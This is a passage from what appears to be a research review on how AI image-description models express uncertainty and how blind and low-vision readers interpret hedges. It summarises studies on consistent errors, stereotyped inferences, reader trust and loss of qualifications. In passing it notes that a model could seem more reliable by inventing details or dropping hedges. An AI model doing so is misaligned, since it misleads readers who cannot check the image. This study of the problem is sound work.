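All the measures of faithfulness above use agreement between a model's answers as a stand-in for its confidence. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 further answers. A common method of detecting errors, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between answers but only 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

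These were text models answering quiz questions, but descriptions of images have the same weakness. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs. The models counted correctly only 17% of the time, and about three-quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data* (2026), which covers question answering and image captioning, also found that models can hallucinate while appearing highly confident.

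Stereotypes are particularly likely to produce agreement. If a model has learned to connect women in scrubs with nursing, it may write "nurse" in all 20 answers whether or not the badge is legible. Faithfulness then requires the flat statement. The invented cases below use the hedges from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning:

| The woman's badge | Answers with "nurse" | Faithful wording | Wording that the picture warrants |
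|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "Registered Nurse" | 20 of 20 | "She is a nurse" | "She is a nurse" |
| Has turned over | 20 of 20 | "She is a nurse" | "She is wearing scrubs", or at most "She is probably a nurse" |
| Reads "Registered Nurse" in small but legible letters | 11 of 20 | "It is possible that she is a nurse" | "She is a nurse" |

In the second case the model is surer than the picture allows, and in the third it is less sure than it should be. Its wording would still score perfectly for faithfulness in the second case and almost perfectly in the third. A calibration test would reveal these mistakes only over many pictures. Even then, if 95% of the women with hidden badges are nurses, a model that is 95% confident about each of them is perfectly calibrated. On a view like Martin Smith's, a statement is warranted only if its being false would call for an explanation, so stating without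 a hedge that one of these women is a nurse would still be unwarranted.

Tan and colleagues suggest consulting a second model, because two models rarely repeat the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen had repeated one. A second model may help less with stereotypes. A false belief about a minor film can be limited to one model, but caption writers in three languages called the same older woman a grandmother, and many models learn from such captions.

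Another approach, mentioned in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), is to score how much the image reduces a model's uncertainty. This is closer to measuring warrant, but the score can understate the image's contribution when the model has a strong prior. If the model is 95% confident without the badge and 100% confident with it, the badge seems to add only five points, although it turns a guess from a base rate into a well-supported claim. Swapping the image, as researchers have done with chest X-rays, would be more revealing.

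The measures also don't distinguish "must" from "definitely". If readers take both "She must be a nurse" and "She is definitely a nurse" as nearly certain, the two sentences get the same decisiveness score, although only the first signals an inference. A model could therefore score as perfectly faithful without ever showing which of its claims it inferred.

### From short answers to descriptions

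Most of this research uses questions with short answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* calls it an open question how well methods for estimating uncertainty in text carry over to images. The faithfulness formula works for a response with several claims, but applying it to descriptions raises at least two problems.

The first is omission. Suppose a model describes the photograph once as showing a nurse and 20 more times as showing a woman in scrubs. None of the 20 contradicts "nurse", so the model's confidence in the word is scored as 1, even though only one of the 21 descriptions uses it. Yona and colleagues had a good reason to count contradictions. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are compatible answers to where Barack Obama was born, and a model that alternates between them isn't in doubt. In a description, though, leaving out a detail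 may be a sign of doubt. An evaluator could ask the model directly what the woman's job is, although asking encourages the model to guess.

The other problem is that faithfulness is averaged across claims. If a description makes nine unhedged claims in which the model is fully confident and one in which its confidence is 0.1, its faithfulness is 1 − 0.9/10, or 0.91, even if the tenth claim is an accusation.

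A single confidence figure also doesn't show why a model is unsure. Yona and colleagues point out in a 2026 paper that an ambiguous question and a gap in knowledge call for different wording. This applies to descriptions of photographs too. A reader who learns that a badge is hidden can look for another picture, and a reader who learns that the badge is in Thai can ask someone who reads Thai.

A test of hedging in descriptions would therefore have to label each atomic claim for more than truth. For the claim "She is probably a nurse", with the badge turned over, the labels might be:

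| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of content | Inference |
| Clue | Scrubs on a hospital ward |
| Default | Most women in scrubs on this ward are nurses |
| Defeaters | None visible, but the badge could have shown one |
| Support from the source | Good for "works in health care", too weak for a flat "nurse" |
| Strength of the wording | About 70%, as readers understand "probably" |
| What the hedge covers | Only her job |
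| Basis given to the reader | None |
| Model's confidence | 20 of 20 answers to a direct question |
| Truth, if known | She is a doctor |

Comparing a claim's wording with its support would show whether the claim is fit for a reader, while a comparison with the model's confidence would show a developer what to repair. If a model writes "nurse" without a hedge at a confidence of 0.6, training it on its own disagreements could teach it to hedge. If its confidence is 1 but the support is weak, the same training would teach it to write "It is certain that she is a nurse", so the developer would first have to make the model less confident when the badge is hidden.

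The label for support is the hardest to get right, because annotators may share a stereotype or, as with the close-up photographs of faces, disagree about what counts as an inference. Researchers could avoid some of this by making three versions of each photograph, with the badge reading "Registered Nurse" in one, reading "Doctor" in another and turned over in the third. Annotators would then only need to read the badge to know which version best supports "nurse". If a model writes "probably a nurse" for all three, its hedge may match its confidence, but it isn't using the badge.

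## What readers make of marked and unmarked inferences

A hedge that fits the evidence is of little use if readers ignore it or later remember the claim without it. This matters especially for blind readers, who often can't compare a description with the picture.

In 2023 nearly 200 blind and low-vision people began testing Be My AI, an app that used GPT-4V to describe photographs taken with a phone. By September there were 16,000 testers, requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI reports that testers worried the model could make basic errors with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". The model told one tester about an item that wasn't on the menu. Be My Eyes, the organisation behind the app, warned users not to rely on it for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street.

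The testers also wanted the app to say more. They asked for descriptions of their own faces and the faces of people they met or saw in social media posts. One was moved by descriptions of relatives, some of whom had died.

### Readers who repair a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with machine-written captions. Four captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants about mistakes and explained that phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed the program's level of confidence.

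In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong those who believed the country's best days were over. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began "I am not really confident", described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant suggested that the tweet would make more sense if the skateboarder was an older man, and said she would probably have shared it. In another tweet, the writer asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, but the hedged caption described a person with a tennis racquet. A participant concluded that this was a tennis player and "maybe she's gay".

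A tweet's picture normally has something to do with its text, so the mismatch was a reason to doubt the caption. These readers treated the caption as true and looked for a story connecting it to the tweet's text. Although the caption was hedged, they added an unwarranted inference of their own, in one case about a woman who didn't exist.

In a second study, 100 blind and visually impaired people read ten tweets. MacLeod and colleagues randomly gave each person one of four styles of caption:

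| | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing that the caption is right | "I'm really confident that's a cat" | "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" |
| Stressing that it could be wrong | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat" |

When a caption didn't fit its tweet, readers trusted it less if the wording stressed possible error (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale). They also found it less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). When a caption did fit, readers found it slightly more helpful with the same wording (4.0 against 3.8). Expressing the uncertainty in words worked about as well as expressing it in numbers.

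These effects are small, and the wording made no significant difference to overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. Some of the verbal pairs also differed in strength, since "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is" expresses far more doubt than its positive counterpart, "I'm only sort of confident". Even a well-worded hedge can't correct a bad estimate, such as the caption that gave a 98% chance that an alligator was a horse.

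### Trust in newer models

Descriptions have improved greatly since then. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people use an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. About 92% of its 551 initial descriptions contained only details that the photograph supported. The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph, it got 22% at least partly wrong and declined to answer another 11%. When participants asked about text or graphics, 35% of the answers contained false information, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. When the text was unreadable, the model still tended to give a confident-sounding answer.

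Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Each rating covered a whole exchange, including the usually accurate first description, so the average doesn't prove that they trusted the app too much. But participants typically gave low ratings when they had acted on an answer or asked a sighted person. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on some cheese. The app's answer was no, but a friend standing nearby saw some. Without the friend, that answer might have received a good rating.

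Other studies suggest that readers catch errors mainly by using information from outside the description. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a participant noticed a wrong measurement from prior knowledge, not because the system had flagged any doubt. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) compared answers from several apps when accuracy mattered. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that people often blamed mistakes on their own camera work or the lighting. Someone who believes this will retake the photograph, which may not help if the model is supplying the detail from its general expectations.

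Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to make it easier to compare descriptions. They asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out claims that were wrong, speculative or matters of opinion. For some images, participants got a single description. For others, they got nine descriptions from three models, either as a list or combined into a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

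| | Single description | List of nine | Combined summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong claims correctly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The comparison slightly favors the longer formats, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. Readers of the longer formats can also miss errors that the models share, since nearly all their flags came from inconsistencies, and one participant felt "pretty secure" about whatever the models agreed on. If all three models called a woman in scrubs a nurse because of the same stereotype, the summary would list "nurse" under agreements.

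When participants saw only one description, they treated hedges as a sign of poor quality. One complained that a caption used "appears to be" for a baseball card even though it went on to name the team. Another considered a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. So a model that marks its uncertainty can seem less reliable than one that states guesses as fact. Missing detail was an even more common reason for distrust than hedging, accounting for 13 of the 24 flags. A model could therefore make its descriptions more convincing by inventing details.

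### Interpretation or bare description

Blind readers disagree about whether a description should stick to what is visible. After the first study by MacLeod and colleagues, one participant wanted less information as long as it was right. Another, who had just learned how wrong the captions were, still wanted more so that he could decide for himself what to trust.

What people want also depends on their purpose. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which people wanted hair colour on dating sites, for example, and seldom wanted subjective details in image descriptions. But blind people who call a sighted assistant sometimes ask for an opinion on their clothes. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, an artist asked whether his clay pieces looked "functional" or "realistic", because he wanted to know how sighted people would interpret them. Another man asked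 what event a photograph showed, whether there were two men in it, and then whether they seemed to be in a relationship. The app correctly inferred that the event was a holiday or festive gathering and confirmed that there were two men. Questions about people made up under 1% of participants' goals, but this may understate the demand, because the app usually declined to answer them.

Chen and colleagues found that participants welcomed differing opinions on subjective matters such as outfits. One said it was interesting that models see things differently, "just like sighted people". If two models like a shirt and a third finds it too formal, the reader learns roughly what to expect from other people, whereas if two read "6 mg" on a bottle and a third reads "8 mg", she learns only that somebody has to check the bottle.

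Together, these studies support giving interpretation when a reader asks for it and keeping it recognisable as interpretation, but not adding it to every description.

### Do hedges change what people do?

Larger experiments have used text answers, whose wording is easier to control. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from what they believed was an AI search engine, and they could follow its links or search the internet. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. In two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

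| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4%* | 74.2% |

*How often people without the AI happened to give its answer.

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, and they mostly helped when the AI was wrong. On those questions, people in the first-person group answered 52% correctly when the AI hedged and 44% when it didn't. When the AI was right, hedging lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. But people without AI answered 65% correctly on the questions the AI got wrong, so hedges only partly undid the harm of a confident wrong answer.

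The hedges in this experiment were as common on right answers as on wrong ones, so they carried no information about which answers were right. Yet people in the first-person group were right about 74% of the time even on answers without a hedge, compared with 64% in the group that never saw a hedge. Kim and colleagues did not test this difference, but it suggests that the hedges worked partly as a general reminder to check. Such a reminder is useful when half the answers are wrong and a search engine is available. Readers of photo captions usually have no reason to be so suspicious and no easy way to check.

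Readers also guessed at why the AI was hedging. Just over half thought it couldn't answer the question properly, but some suspected it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limits (21% against 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought the question was hard or the sources conflicted. This gives some support to Reuters' dislike of "it was not known", which leaves out who doesn't know.

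People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to leave the hedges out.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) looked at hedges that do carry information, asking 301 people to estimate from a model's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. With ordinary explanations, readers gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities did so 75–78% of the time, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

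In a second experiment, explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

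However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A blind reader who learns that a caption is doubtful is in much the same position unless she can ask someone or find another picture.

### How likely is "likely"?

A hedge can also fail because writer and reader attach different probabilities to it. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A survey that Andrew and Michael Mauboussin published in 2018 found much the same range for "real possibility".

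People agree more about "likely", but individual readers still put it anywhere from barely above even to around 90%, with averages that tend to fall near 70%. The official scales used by American intelligence analysts and climate scientists also define the word differently. Suppose a hospital's press officers print a person's job title only if it is at least 80% certain. Given the caption "likely a nurse", an officer who reads "likely" as 85% will print the title, and one who reads it as 65% will leave it out.

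The psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event it described was common. A reader who expects women in scrubs to be nurses may therefore take "likely a nurse" to be nearly certain when it describes a woman and much less certain when it describes a man. The stereotype could affect the reader's conclusion even if the model's hedge was fair.

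Printing a number next to a probability phrase helps readers understand it. David Budescu and colleagues tested statements by the UN's climate panel in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the official meanings. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the text also gave the numerical range. In a caption, though, "probably a nurse (70%)" would help only if the 70% had a better basis than how often the model gives the same answer.

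What people do with a phrase can be a better guide than the number they give for it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how it began:

| Wording | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
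| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

The percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 readers per phrase, so small differences mean little. But "most likely" evidently barely discouraged reliance, while "not sure, maybe" discouraged nearly everyone. A model has few phrases in between for expressing moderate doubt, and "pretty sure" would be odd in a caption.

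### Remembering more than the source showed

A reader who understood the hedge may later forget it. In 1973 the psychologists Marcia Johnson, John Bransford and Susan Solomon read people short stories. In one, John was pounding a nail to fix a birdhouse, and many listeners later thought they had heard that he was using a hammer. They rarely made this mistake when the story said he was looking for the nail instead. Amy Hannigan and Mark Reinitz found something similar with pictures in 2001. People who had seen slides of oranges scattered on a supermarket floor often mistakenly remembered seeing a shopper pull one from the bottom of the pile.

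Both inferences are reasonable defaults. The mistake was to remember them as part of the source.

People can also remember more of a scene than a picture showed. In a 1989 study, Helene Intraub and Michael Richardson showed people close-up photographs for 15 seconds each and later asked them to draw some from memory. Nearly all the drawings showed more of the scene than the photographs had. One photograph cut off the edges of some dustbins in front of a fence, but people drew the bins whole, with more fence around them. In a recognition test, people who saw the identical close-up again tended to think the original had shown a wider view. Intraub and Richardson called this *boundary extension*. On Intraub's account, viewers understand a photograph as part of a continuous scene, and later mistake some of what they expected beyond the edge for something they saw.

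For three decades, psychologists treated boundary extension as close to universal. Then Wilma Bainbridge and Chris Baker tested 1,000 varied images in 2020 and found that people remembered scenes as cropped about as often as they remembered them as extended. They argued that earlier studies had relied too heavily on close-ups of a few objects. Intraub objected to their method and pointed out that researchers already knew the effect was weaker for wide views. Later work by Feikai Lin, Alon Hafri and Michael Bonner suggests a way to reconcile the results. They found that memory shifts towards the distance from which people usually see that kind of scene, so people remember a tight view as wider than it was and an unusually distant view as closer.

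If this is right, boundary extension is one case of memory drifting towards what is normal. Someone who saw the photograph of the man on the corner, cropped at the chest, might later remember a little more of his coat than it showed. The extension is usually too small to include his legs, but the hammer and the oranges suggest that the viewer could also come to remember him as standing. An editor who wants to know what a photograph shows should therefore look at it again instead of asking a colleague who saw it last week.

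### When the hedge falls off

These memory experiments show that people can forget which details came from the source and which they supplied themselves. A hedge marks a detail as inferred, and readers could easily forget that too, remembering "probably a nurse" as "a nurse". None of the experiments tested hedges, however.

Some evidence points the other way. Kris Liu and Jean Fox Tree reported in 2012 that people who retold a story tended to leave out details the first speaker had hedged, even though they remembered those details well. Leaving out "probably a nurse" does little harm, but leaving out "possibly allergic to penicillin" could be dangerous.

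Models lose qualifications as well. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 machine-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals in 2025. Most of the ten models they tested often turned limited findings into broader claims, and in one comparison the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to do so. These were claims about how widely a result applies, not guesses about photographs, but the pressure to shorten is the same. A caption might pass through these versions:

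| Where it appears | Text |
|---|---|
| Original description | "A woman in scrubs, probably a nurse, is adjusting a drip." |
| Short version for a web page | "Nurse adjusting a drip" |
| Search keyword | "nurse" |

By the second row, the inference is stated as fact, although nobody set out to mislead. The editor cut the words that seemed least important, which usually include a hedge.

If a developer expects people or programs to shorten a description, it is safer to state the clue and leave out the inference. "A woman in scrubs is adjusting a drip" contains no hedge that an editor could cut, although a careless editor could still replace "woman in scrubs" with "nurse". An inference worth keeping can go in its own sentence, such as "Her scrubs suggest that she works in health care", so that an editor can delete it whole.

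Software could also store each inference in its own field, along with the clue behind it, and always copy the two together. This would protect the search keyword better than any adverb, but only if every program that handles the data keeps the field.
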